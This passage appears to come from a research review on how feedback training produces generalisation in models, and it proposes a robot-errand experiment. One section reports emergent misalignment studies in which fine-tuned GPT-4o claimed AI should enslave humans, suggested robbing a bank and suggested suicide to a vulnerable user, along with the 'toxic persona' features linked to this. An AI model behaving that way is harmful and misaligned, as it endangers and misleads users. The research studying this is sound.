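Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, looked for the same behaviour in diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise. They trained the models from scratch on labelled drawings, again without feedback, then asked for images with sizes, positions, angles and numbers of objects outside the training range. They compared the results with a baseline that always gives the nearest value from training.

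The clearest example of repeating an old behaviour came from models that had learned to draw arrows at four angles (45°, 135°, 225° and 315°). When asked for other angles, such as 15° or 345°, they drew nearly every arrow at the nearest trained angle, so a request for 15° would give 45°. None of the arrows was within 5° of the requested angle.

However, models did not generally fall back in this way. Other models trained on every whole degree from 45° to 315° got an average of 68% of the angles outside that range right, compared with 11% for the baseline. Unlike the models with four angles, they also received the angle in a form that treats 0° and 360° as the same. Models trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with radii up to about 24 pixels, but failed at 27 and above. Some failures did not resemble any training example. For instance, one model drew X-shaped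 blobs near 0°.

Chance also affected what the model learned. Sethi and colleagues trained the angle model ten times on the same data with different random starting points. All ten were equally accurate within the training range. Outside it, four had average errors below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three had errors above 40°. A single training run would therefore not have reliably shown what the method usually learns.

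Accuracy on new combinations of colour and shape depended more on the variety of combinations in training than on the number of images. With about 15,000 training images in every case, accuracy on held-out combinations was around 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and 100% when it appeared in six or more. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy.

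### Looking for fallback in an experiment

Fallback is useful evidence because an experimenter can predict the wrong answer. Outside the training range, retrieval and interpolation tend to produce an answer at or near the edge of that range. If the largest trained angle is 315°, no blend of trained angles will produce 345°, but a general rule for drawing arrows might.

The experimenter can tell retrieval from interpolation by testing a value between the trained ones. A system trained on angles of 45° and 135° and asked for 90° will draw one of the trained angles if it retrieves, and something close to 90° if it interpolates.

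The test must be hard enough that a model fails if it only repeats its trained answers. Sethi and colleagues' models trained on angles in whole degrees also had to draw the half degrees in between, and any answer within 5° counted as correct. A model that always gave the nearest trained angle would have scored 100%, so a perfect score on this test is no evidence that a model has learned more than its training examples.

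With separate categories, the experimenter can count each kind of error. Suppose the robot with 36 errands fails 20 times to put the cup on the shelf. If it chose at random among the other five destinations, the cup would end up in the bowl about four times. If it ends up there 18 times, the robot is probably repeating its approved errand with the cup and the bowl. In Countdown, the experimenter could count how often a model that fails on a puzzle built from (A/B + C)/D tries the closest trained pattern, (A/B − C)/D.

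A system that doesn't fall back may still lack a general rule, since it may fail in some other way or search until it finds an answer that works. Human judges can also miss fallback. A robot that puts the cup in the bowl may do it smoothly because people have approved that errand before, and a judge who pays more attention to the movement than to the instruction could easily approve it again. The experimenter should therefore record where the cup ended up separately from the judge's rating.

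## Can reasoning traces and internal features show where a behaviour came from?

Zhao and colleagues' small models sometimes reached the right answer through steps that were all wrong, which was visible only in their written reasoning. Evidence about how a system reached its answers can therefore show whether it used a rule or a shortcut, even when both would produce the same score.

Researchers can look for the difference between generalisation and recombination in a model's reasoning trace, the steps it writes before its answer. They can also look in its activations, the numbers it computes internally, which they can record and change.

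### A model whose every step can be checked

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) generated all of their model's data themselves, so they knew what it had been trained on. They invented a grammar of 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more strings of two to six letters. For example, "a" can become "qs", "q" can become "nd" and "s" can become "iq". Every expansion is unique, so the rules also work in reverse. They trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of these steps, in both directions.

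In the reinforcement learning stage, the model received a long string and had to contract it to the single letter it came from. It could turn "ndiq" into "qiq", then "qs", then "a". The reward was automatic: 1 if the answer had the right format and ended in the right letter, and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the steps were valid, but a program could check them afterwards and sort them into four kinds:

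- a primitive contraction applies one rule, as in "qiq" to "qs";
- a macro contraction does several dependent steps at once, as in "qiq" to "a";
- a parallel contraction applies separate rules at once, as in "ndiq" to "qs";
- a spurious contraction is any other step, and is invalid.

The pretraining data contained only primitive steps. The model could write at most 256 tokens, and the harder problems were hard because they took more tokens than that to solve one rule at a time. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level, then 3, 1, 0 and 0 at the next four. All 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels failed, which is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 11,000. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

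Because of the length limit, the experiment shows only that training added a shorter way of working. The pretrained model might have solved the same problems with more space.

The traces show how the shorter way developed. At first, successful attempts consisted mostly of primitive contractions, and training made the model better at these. Macro contractions began to increase after about 5,000 training steps and overtook primitive ones at about 12,500. Parallel contractions came later. By the end, most of the macros the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was relying on a stock of shortcuts rather than finding new ones by luck each time.

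Rejection fine-tuning, which had also done badly on the string functions, improved faster at first and then levelled off. It produced plenty of new kinds of step, but most were spurious. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by what each method does with failures. Suppose n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and a certain step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO encourages or discourages the step according to the sign of

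- k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a spurious step appears in one success and both failures. The share of successes containing the step minus the share of failures containing it is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole successful attempt, including the spurious step.

The shortcuts also depended on pretraining. They never reliably appeared when contractions were rare in the pretraining data. In a control, the team kept the number of contractions higher but made them less likely to follow one another, and the model still developed few shortcuts. Besides knowing the separate rules, the model needed practice at applying them in sequence, even though none of that practice was aimed at solving a problem.

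### Shortcuts that work with new parts

In this grammar, a macro is always a fixed string of letters, so the model might have memorised the shortcuts that earned rewards. To test for this, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits in which the variable names kept changing. They replaced the operations' names with meaningless tokens, taught the model to remove one operation at a time, and then rewarded it only for the final answer.

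The starting model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within its length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 longer problems within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and none contained an invalid step.

The table shows how often the trained model correctly used four shortcuts on test circuits where they applied. "Xor" is true when its two inputs differ, so "Y xor Y" is always false.

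| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) becomes X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not-Y) becomes X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) becomes X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X becomes X | no | 0 of 11 |

The model learned more than fixed strings, since it used the first two shortcuts with new variables every time. All of the first three shortcuts remove an expression whose value never changes. The fourth works for a different reason, and the model never used it. The model seems to have learned a rule for one family of shortcuts rather than how to simplify circuits in general. The evidence from the third shortcut is weaker than it looks, because the model may have used it on some training problems and earned rewards for doing so, even though none required it.

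### Written steps and real computation

In the grammar experiment, the written steps are part of the computation because each one starts from the string the model has just written. When a language model explains its answer in ordinary prose, the answer may not depend on the explanation in this way.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, describe a model whose responses to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high. It had stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only the final answer, though it still wrote solutions of normal length to new problems. The written steps were therefore unnecessary for the training problems, perhaps because the model had memorised the answers. In another test, the team disabled some of a model's internal features, and the model kept writing what looked like orderly reasoning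 but with the wrong numbers.

An invalid step in a trace is good evidence that a model did not follow the intended rule. A valid trace is weaker evidence that it did, because the model may have reached the answer in some other way. Even in the grammar, where each step is certain, the trace shows which shortcut the model used but not how the network produced it.

### Following features through training

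A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations down into a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

If researchers train a separate autoencoder at each stage of a language model's training, they can't easily match features across stages. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder, with 12,288 features, on activations collected at 13 points during the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model received an automatic reward for a correct mathematical answer in a required format.

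Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly near the model's output. Those that became more active were linked to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that became less active were linked to the objects and units in the problem, and to connecting phrases. The team then added the strengthened features to the base model's activations, without training the base model.

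| | Base model | Base model with added features | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| used the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| correct, in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| correct, in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

By the measure used for the reward, accuracy more than tripled during training. But the base model already got nearly as many answers right and failed to format them properly. Adding the features reproduced this change in format. According to the paper's abstract, the features recovered around 80% of the gain, although by these figures they recovered all of it.

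Longer training did improve mathematical accuracy. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy counting answers in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in that test. The format had changed much earlier, and about 86% of the total strengthening of features occurred within 50 steps.

Du and colleagues also looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, and about 24% of its individual attempts were correct. The ability seemed new only because the original test took one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next token.

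A few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On MATH-500, a harder set, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. Better use of an existing ability can explain most of the trained model's gain on GSM8K, but less of its gain on MATH-500.

### Removing features and adding them

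A feature that changes during training may have nothing to do with a new behaviour, so researchers test it by intervening. In ablation, they remove the feature and see whether the behaviour disappears. In injection, they add the feature to a model that lacks the behaviour and see whether the behaviour appears.

Du and colleagues found a small set of features that seemed to be involved in arithmetic. Ablating them in the trained model lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while ablating a set of format features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ablating random sets of the same size also had almost no effect. The trained model therefore relied on the arithmetic features. But ablation can't show whether reinforcement learning created them, because a model may rely just as much on features from pretraining.

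Injecting the arithmetic features into the base model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. A successful injection would have shown that the base model already had everything else it needed. The failure is harder to interpret, because the base model may have lacked something else or the team may have added the features at the wrong times or strengths. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the base model, and Du and colleagues suggest that arithmetic needs a process that keeps them active.

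Their method could also have missed new features. The autoencoder captured less than half of the variation in the activations, and the team measured the main changes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun its answer. They designed a test with known artificial features to check whether the method could detect a new one, but they don't report the results. The interventions also gave clear results only in the smallest of the three model sizes they studied.

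### Misconduct that was not in the training data

Injection has worked better for an unwanted behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with none before fine-tuning. For GPT-4.1, a more capable model, the figure was about 50%. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment.

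Retrieval can't easily explain the wider misconduct, because the fine-tuning data contained only code. The code alone can't explain it either, because the same answers did not produce the misconduct when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the intention that seems to lie behind the examples. Similarity to the training data still mattered, since the model misbehaved more often when it had to answer in the form of Python code.

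Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank in its suggestions. The researchers looked for the cause of such behaviour inside the model.

The team used a sparse autoencoder trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, and narrowed its 2.1 million features down in three steps:

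1. They measured which features became more active after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept 1,000.
2. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misconduct, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.
3. They subtracted these from the fine-tuned models, which reduced the misconduct.

The most powerful feature, which the team named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character in pretraining, and that the fine-tuning strengthened the ones most likely to give bad advice. On their account, the misconduct spread because those characters also do other bad things.

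On this account, training draws out an ability the model already had. The best evidence is that adding one feature to the original model produced misconduct without any harmful training. A persona may be easier to inject than arithmetic because it can stay the same throughout an answer, while a calculation has to change at every step.

### Challenges to the persona account

No single feature explains all the misconduct. The toxic persona produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did produce more factual errors. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with misconduct, although features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play grew stronger in every model. Steering can also leave much of the behaviour in place. *Activation Steering for Aligned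 Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that pushing a fine-tuned Llama model's activations towards honesty cut harmful answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

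Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misconduct, as if the old persona had returned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an even faster recovery in a Qwen model, after 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Abrupt changes in the model's weights also did not consistently coincide with changes in its behaviour. These findings are a good reason to distrust quick recovery as evidence for a persona. They are less of a problem for the steering results, because Rao and colleagues did not add or remove any features and studied only one model.

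A feature found after harmful fine-tuning may have caused the behaviour or may only be a useful description of it. To help distinguish these, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona before any harmful fine-tuning and compares its interventions with matched random ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly. This is a correlation, but it too suggests that part of the pattern existed before fine-tuning.

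### From imitation to learned rewards

Most of these models learned by imitating bad answers. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, using another language model to reward it for incorrect advice or insecure code. Misconduct spread in this case too. Because a reward carries far less information than a written example, the team takes this spread as a sign that the training drew on something the model already had. In its reasoning traces, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona, which supports this interpretation, but often it mentioned no persona.

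The same paper includes a case closer to ordinary human feedback. OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-4o against a reward model to answer every request, leaving out examples of refusal. The GPT-4o model misbehaved on 7% of the test, including by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user who had not asked about it. The misbehaviour was limited to a few subjects. Wang and colleagues think it was probably an unintended result of the training, but they don't separate the effects of the reward model and the missing refusals.

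A reward model can itself generalise in a harmful direction. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned a reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. A language model had written the answers, so these were not real human judgements. Before training, the reward model never preferred the harmful answer in seven other fields of advice. It did so in 86% of cases after training on medicine and 97% after training on finance. On broader questions, such as what the model would wish for, the figures were only 17% and 37%.

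Their control shows that an internal change that accompanies a new behaviour may not be its cause. The training that produced the reversal reduced the angle between the reward model's representations of good and harmful answers from about 28° to 3.5°. Training another copy to score politer medical answers higher reduced the angle to about 4°, but that copy still scored the sound answer higher about 90% of the time. The two copies differed in how their representations lined up with the part of the network that computes the score.

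Puri and Prakash also trained language models directly on the same comparisons, and none of the models' 800 answers to open questions was misaligned. The reward model changed far more than these language models did, but Puri and Prakash did not train a language model on its scores.

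## What experiment would tell the explanations apart?

The robot with 36 errands is small enough for one experiment to test all the explanations. The design proposed below uses the same grid of six objects and six destinations, with 24 errands judged and 12 held out. Most of its parts come from published studies, but nobody appears to have combined them with human judges.

### Checking what the robot already knows

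The researchers begin by searching everything the robot trained on for the 12 held-out errands. They can't stop at the robot's own demonstrations, because an errand missing from those may appear elsewhere in the training data. For example, *Traj2Action* (2025) reports that a robot put a tomato in a blue tray in 3 of 25 trials, although its 213 robot demonstrations used only a yellow one. But the system had also trained on 635 recordings of human hands, which used both trays.

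They should also count how often each pairing occurs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) published such a count in *H3-World* for a video generator that people steer with character and camera commands. Of the 135 valid pairs of commands, 83 occurred in training. The 20 most common pairs made up 71.4% of the 291,264 training prompts, while some pairs occurred only once or twice.

Even one training example can matter. Wang and colleagues trained a robot to place an object and then press a button, using demonstrations of 4 of the 64 possible tasks. It succeeded on 0.4% of the others. Adding one demonstration of every task raised that to 54.7%. A single stray example would probably help less, because those demonstrations showed the robot many different combinations, but it would still mean that the errand was not new.

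Next, the researchers make sure the robot has 12 primitive skills: grasping each of the six objects, and taking whatever is in the gripper to each of the six destinations. They teach the destinations with a plain wooden block, so that this training includes none of the 36 errands. If the robot then performs a skill 59 times without failing, its success rate is above 95% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. Two such skills in a row should work at least 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time, if they fail independently.

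Small weaknesses in component skills can cause large failures on tasks that combine them. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught small networks to find routes through one room, then trained them on longer routes pieced together from their own answers, with no human feedback. A network that started at 99.4% accuracy on one room ended at 80.9% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% ended at 19.4%.

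A skill can also work alone but fail after another skill. Yang and colleagues trained three robot models on separate segments of their cube-and-plate demonstrations, then had them carry out the two required skills in turn. The models succeeded on only 13% to 26% of the new pairs, possibly because a grasp can leave the block at an angle that the placing skill was not trained on. The researchers should test the destination skills with the block held at the various heights and angles that the six grasps produce.

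### Choosing the held-out errands

The original grid leaves four judged errands for every object and every destination. The researchers train three versions of the robot, each with a different 12 errands held out, so that every errand is held out once. This way, the result doesn't depend on whether one set of held-out errands happens to be easy.

Keeping the coverage equal matters because a model can know a skill but be worse at combining it with others if it has never practised doing so. Shin and colleagues also taught a language model 119 text-processing commands, then trained it on chains of them. Its accuracy on new chains was 88% when all the commands had appeared in training chains, 73% when one had not and 46% when none had. In a harder version of the robot experiment, one object would appear in no judged errand. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports a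 comparable test with writing skills, using imitation instead of feedback. Models trained to combine skills from some categories also got better at combining skills from categories left out of training.

### A bell, a longer bench and two swapped words

Success on the 12 errands could still come from adding up what the robot knows about the object and the destination. To test for more than that, the researchers add a rule that depends on how the two relate. The robot should ring a bell after an errand if the object and destination belong to the same secret group:

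- the cup, sponge and bottle go with the shelf, bowl and drawer;
- the apple, phone and spoon go with the tray, sink and box.

The instructions never mention the bell. The judges know the groups and prefer clips in which the robot rings it correctly. Each object and each destination appears in four judged errands, two that call for the bell and two that don't. The best additive model therefore gives every errand a 1/2 chance of calling for the bell. But the judged errands contain enough information to work out the groups. For example, the cup and the sponge both call for the bell at the drawer, and the sponge also calls for it at the shelf, so the cup should call for it there too.

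The researchers also rearrange the bench so that the groups alternate, in the order shelf, tray, bowl, sink, drawer, box. If the destinations are evenly spaced, a robot that copies its behaviour from the nearest judged destination for the same object will get the bell wrong on 10 of the 12 errands. The rule is artificial, but human preferences often depend on relations too, as with the phone and the sink.

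The second test measures how success changes with distance from the judged errands. Errands have too few parts for Camposampiero and colleagues' similarity index, so the researchers use physical distance. They train some robots on a bench with 30 cm between destinations and others on a bench with 90 cm. Blended movements should become less accurate as the gaps widen, so the wider spacing should reduce interpolating robots' success more on the held-out errands than on the judged ones. For robots with a general rule, the reduction should be about the same on both.

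A third instructed step would allow a finer scale. In Wang and colleagues' button task, every combination contains three pairs: object and container, object and button, and container and button. For training sets of the same size, success on new combinations generally rose with the number of these pairs the robot had seen. Training on 16 combinations that covered every pair exactly once gave 78.2% success on the rest, about the same as the 78.6% overall after training on all 64.

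For the third test, the researchers swap the meanings of "shelf" and "drawer" after the main tests. Judges have already approved both destinations for the sponge and the phone, so the robot gets new feedback on those two objects only. The researchers then tell it to put the cup in the "drawer", which now means the shelf. A robot that retrieves will take the cup to the drawer, which judges used to approve, while one that has a single meaning for each word, shared by all objects, will take it to the shelf. The same test works for the apple, spoon and bottle, and the correct errand is held out in all four cases. Swapping "sink" and "box" in another copy of the robot adds four more cases.

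Success here would be good evidence of a general rule, but failure would be harder to interpret, because feedback on two objects is also compatible with the words having changed meaning only for those objects. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler change by giving a robot new instructions partway through an errand. Their improved policy kept reaching for the red cube when the new instruction changed only the plate, and switched to another cube when the instruction changed the cube. This is evidence that the policy followed the words, though the words kept their usual meanings.

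Finally, the researchers test for a new primitive by fitting a shallow insert in the drawer, so the robot has to lay the bottle flat. None of the 12 skills includes this movement.

### Controls

Each control removes one thing that could explain success on the held-out errands.

| Control | What it would mean if the control did as well |
|---|---|
| base model with 300 attempts at each errand | the ability was there before the feedback |
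| imitation of the approved attempts | good examples are enough |
| feedback on single skills only | the robot needed better parts, not practice at combining them |
| shuffled feedback | extra practice is enough, whatever people prefer |
| nearest-neighbour policy | repeating a judged errand is enough |

If the base model fails all 300 attempts at an errand, its success rate is probably below 1%. *H3-World* shows that without this control, we could credit training with an ability the base model already had. When a camera had to keep turning in one direction, the original video model separated left from right as well as the adapted one, with scores of 301.8 and 300.5. Training made a clear difference only when the direction had to change partway through the clip.

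The imitation control needs the same number of attempts and a similar amount of training as the adapted policy. The single-skill control needs the same number of judgements. Fu and Liu ran a related comparison with automatic rewards for language tasks. Rewarding correct parts mainly improved the parts. Rewarding correct structure improved the structure more and left the parts about as accurate, so better parts alone are weak evidence of which feedback a system received.

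The researchers shuffle the feedback by keeping the same clips and number of comparisons but picking the winner of each comparison at random. The robot still practises, but the reward no longer reflects what people wanted.

The nearest-neighbour policy is a program that finds the most similar judged errand and repeats its movements. It can do well if its collection includes recordings of the new task. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes a robot trained only to open a cabinet. When told to place a bottle or close the cabinet, it still made the opening movement, and succeeded in 10% of trials with the bottle and 0% with the cabinet. When it could look up recordings of human hands doing the new tasks, it succeeded in 80% of trials with the bottle and 30% with the cabinet. In the proposed experiment, the program can look up only the 24 judged errands.

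### Was it the policy or the reward model?

With human feedback, two networks might generalise. The policy may carry out an errand it has never practised, or the reward model may correctly score an errand that no person has judged and so train the policy to do it. An ordinary experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, so the researchers train four versions of the robot that differ only in how training handles the 12 held-out errands.

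| | Policy has not practised the 12 | Policy has practised the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model has seen no judgements of them | any new success comes from the policy generalising | the reward model must generalise to give useful scores |
| Reward model has seen judgements of them | shows whether these judgements help indirectly | shows what the robot can learn with direct feedback |

Suppose the success rate on the 12 errands is 20% in both versions without practice, 70% with practice and an unfamiliar reward model, and 90% with practice and direct judgements. The policy has generalised a little without practice. Practice adds 50 points with the unfamiliar reward model and 70 with direct judgements, so the reward model generalised well enough to provide about 71% of the gain from direct judgements. If all four versions had scored about 85%, the policy would have needed neither practice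 nor judgements. Running the top-right version with shuffled scores would check whether practice alone produced the gain.

The bottom-left version is hard to build, because people have to judge errands that the policy has never attempted. Other copies of the robot can record clips of those errands. These copies should be at a similar stage of training, since *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that judges trained on other models' answers became more accurate on similar answers but did not improve the policy. All four reward models should receive the same total number of judgements.

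The reward model has to know which errand it is scoring. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives a simple way to do this, by fitting one reward model to comparisons from many tasks:

- r(τ, ℓ) = φ(τ) · LM(ℓ).

Here τ is the clip, ℓ is the written instruction, φ is a network that turns the clip into a list of numbers, and LM is a fixed language model that does the same for the instruction. The reward is high when the two lists point the same way. If LM represents "put the cup on the shelf" roughly as a cup part plus a shelf part, the reward for this new instruction is the sum of two scores the model has already learned. The bell case is harder because φ would have to compute from the clip whether the object and destination belong together.

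Judges should sometimes compare clips of different errands under the same instruction, such as one clip of a cup going into the bowl and one of a sponge, when the instruction names the cup. If every clip shows the correct errand, the reward model can learn to score clips without using the instruction. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) found that reward models did better on new data when their training comparisons were well connected to the test responses and the differences in reward were large.

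We have some reason to expect more from the reward model than from the policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) argues that judging a good answer can be easier to learn than producing one, and supports this with experiments on summaries. But the argument doesn't explain every difference between reward models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them, so difficulty in producing answers can't be why such models generalise worse. Comparing the four versions of the robot would directly measure the gap between the reward model and the policy.

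The experiment has to measure success separately from the judges' preferences. In *RoboArena* (2025), people compared robot policies and also scored how much of each task the robot had completed. Their preferences and scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons, in one case because the judge preferred a robot that moved more decisively. In the proposed experiment, sensors record where the object ends up and whether the bell rang. The researchers should also decide in advance when to stop training, because the stopping point could reverse the result. Raychev and colleagues found that one policy had a higher peak rating than another but was behind it by step 460, at 501 to 542.

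Published studies cover some of these conditions. *PrefO2O* (2026) trains a reward model on preferences from earlier tasks, then lets a robot practise a new task without human feedback on it, which corresponds to the top-right version. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does much the same with a reward model learned from demonstrations, and reports that it made an existing two-armed robot policy five times better on real tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna, 2022) also starts from earlier tasks but then asks for a few comparisons on the new one, including from real users. This is close to the bottom-right version, and it needed a twentieth of the usual feedback. No study seems to compare all four conditions with human judges.

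### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for a robot whose base model has failed the held-out errands. If the base model often succeeds at them, later success doesn't require any of these explanations.

| Test | Retrieval | Interpolation | General rule | New primitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 held-out errands | mostly fails | succeeds close to judged errands | succeeds if both parts are reliable | no clear prediction |
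| typical mistake | does an approved errand instead | stops between destinations | drops or misplaces the object | no clear prediction |
| longer bench | still does the wrong errand | held-out errands suffer most | all errands suffer about equally | no clear prediction |
| bell | right half the time or less | right half the time or less | right if the rule covers relations | no clear prediction |
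| swapped words | old meaning for other objects | new meaning for similar objects | new meaning for all objects | no clear prediction |
| bottle in shallow drawer | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |

A robot may pass some tests and fail others. If it does all 12 errands, follows the swapped words and rings the bell at random, it has a general way of combining an object with a destination but hasn't learned how they relate. The additive model would then be a good description of what it knows. A robot could also use a rule for the tray and retrieval for the drawer, so the researchers should report the result for each errand as well as the average.

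### How many errands are enough?

Repeating a sequence of skills gives a better estimate of the robot's success rate on that sequence, but doesn't show how it does on others. *RoboCoach* (2026) describes a test of one training method on four held-out sequences, two on each of two robots. With 20 trials per sequence, the success rates were 65%, 15%, 25% and 35%, an average of 35%. Treating the 80 trials as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 45%. Treating the four sequences as the sample gives about 1% to 69%, which better reflects how the method might do on a fifth sequence.

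The comparison policy failed every trial. But even if the other policy did better on all four sequences, a two-sided sign test would give p = 2 × 1/2⁴ = 0.125. A study with only four sequences can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold with this test, however many trials it runs on each.

The proposed experiment therefore counts errands. For each of the 12, the researchers compare the adapted policy's success rate with a control's and record which is higher. If feedback made no difference, each would be equally likely to win, and the probability of a result at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is

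- 2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.04.

The two-sided p-value for a 9 to 3 split is 2 × (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.15, so the adapted policy must win on at least 10 errands. The same threshold applies to the bell, where a guess is right half the time.

This is a demanding test for a small sample. If the adapted policy has an 80% chance of winning on any given errand, it will reach 10 wins only about 56% of the time. Combining the three versions of the robot gives 36 held-out errands, and the policy has about a 96% chance of winning the required 25. These figures assume that errands are independent, which isn't quite true, because a robot that handles spoons badly will do so on both of its held-out spoon errands.

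The researchers should name the main comparison in advance. With five controls, a policy has five chances to beat one of them by luck. A stricter threshold of 0.01 for each comparison would require 11 wins out of 12. But no correction is needed if the conclusion requires beating all five controls, because each added control makes a false success less likely.

Training runs also differ by chance, as Sethi and colleagues found with their ten image models, so five runs of each version would be reasonable. With three sets of held-out errands, the seven kinds of trained robot (the four reward-and-practice versions and the controls for imitation, single skills and shuffling) would require 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 robots, or 210 with both lengths of bench. Training Hopper in one behaviour took almost an hour of human judgements. At that rate, 24 errands would take up to 24 hours per robot, or about 2,500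 hours for 105 robots.

It would be cheaper to have a program do the judging in the full experiment, then repeat only the four main versions with human judges. With three sets of errands and one run of each, the repeat would need 12 robots and under 300 hours. If the human and automatic results were similar, the full experiment would be a reasonable guide to the versions people hadn't judged.

### Objections

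The researchers chose the primitive skills, but the robot may divide the work differently. It might have one skill for high places and another for low ones, instead of one for each destination. A held-out errand would then be less new to the robot than it appears in the grid. If success depends more on the destination's height than on its name, the researchers have chosen the wrong skills. They can't rule out every other way of dividing the work, so a claim about compositional generalisation always depends on a stated list of skills.

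Choosing the labellers raises a similar problem, because a reward model might learn the habits of a few people and fail to predict anyone else's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues checked this by training reward models on four groups of labellers and testing them on a fifth. Accuracy was about 70% for the new group and 72% for the familiar ones, so this was a small problem for InstructGPT. But all the labellers came from the same pool, and the test did not hold out any combination of skills.

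The most serious objection is that results from a small robot may not apply to large models. A model with broad pretraining may have learned from millions of examples that objects and places can go together in any combination, while the small robot has only 24 examples. The small experiment can still show whether feedback can teach such a rule and whether the tests can detect it, but researchers would have to run the tests on a large model to find out what happens there. *H3-World* would be a good place to start because its 52 unseen pairs are already listed. Chen and colleagues showed sample videos for only one of these pairs and called for more systematic tests. If all 52 were tested, an adapted model would need to beat a control on at least 34.

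Nobody outside the company can do the first step for many large models, because the pretraining data is closed. Researchers can instead use an open model such as Olmo 3, or invent objects, words and rules that no earlier data could contain, such as the secret groups for the bell. With a closed model and ordinary errands, they can still measure what the feedback changed by comparing the model before and after it. But they can't tell whether the base model learned to combine skills in general or had already seen the errand in a video.
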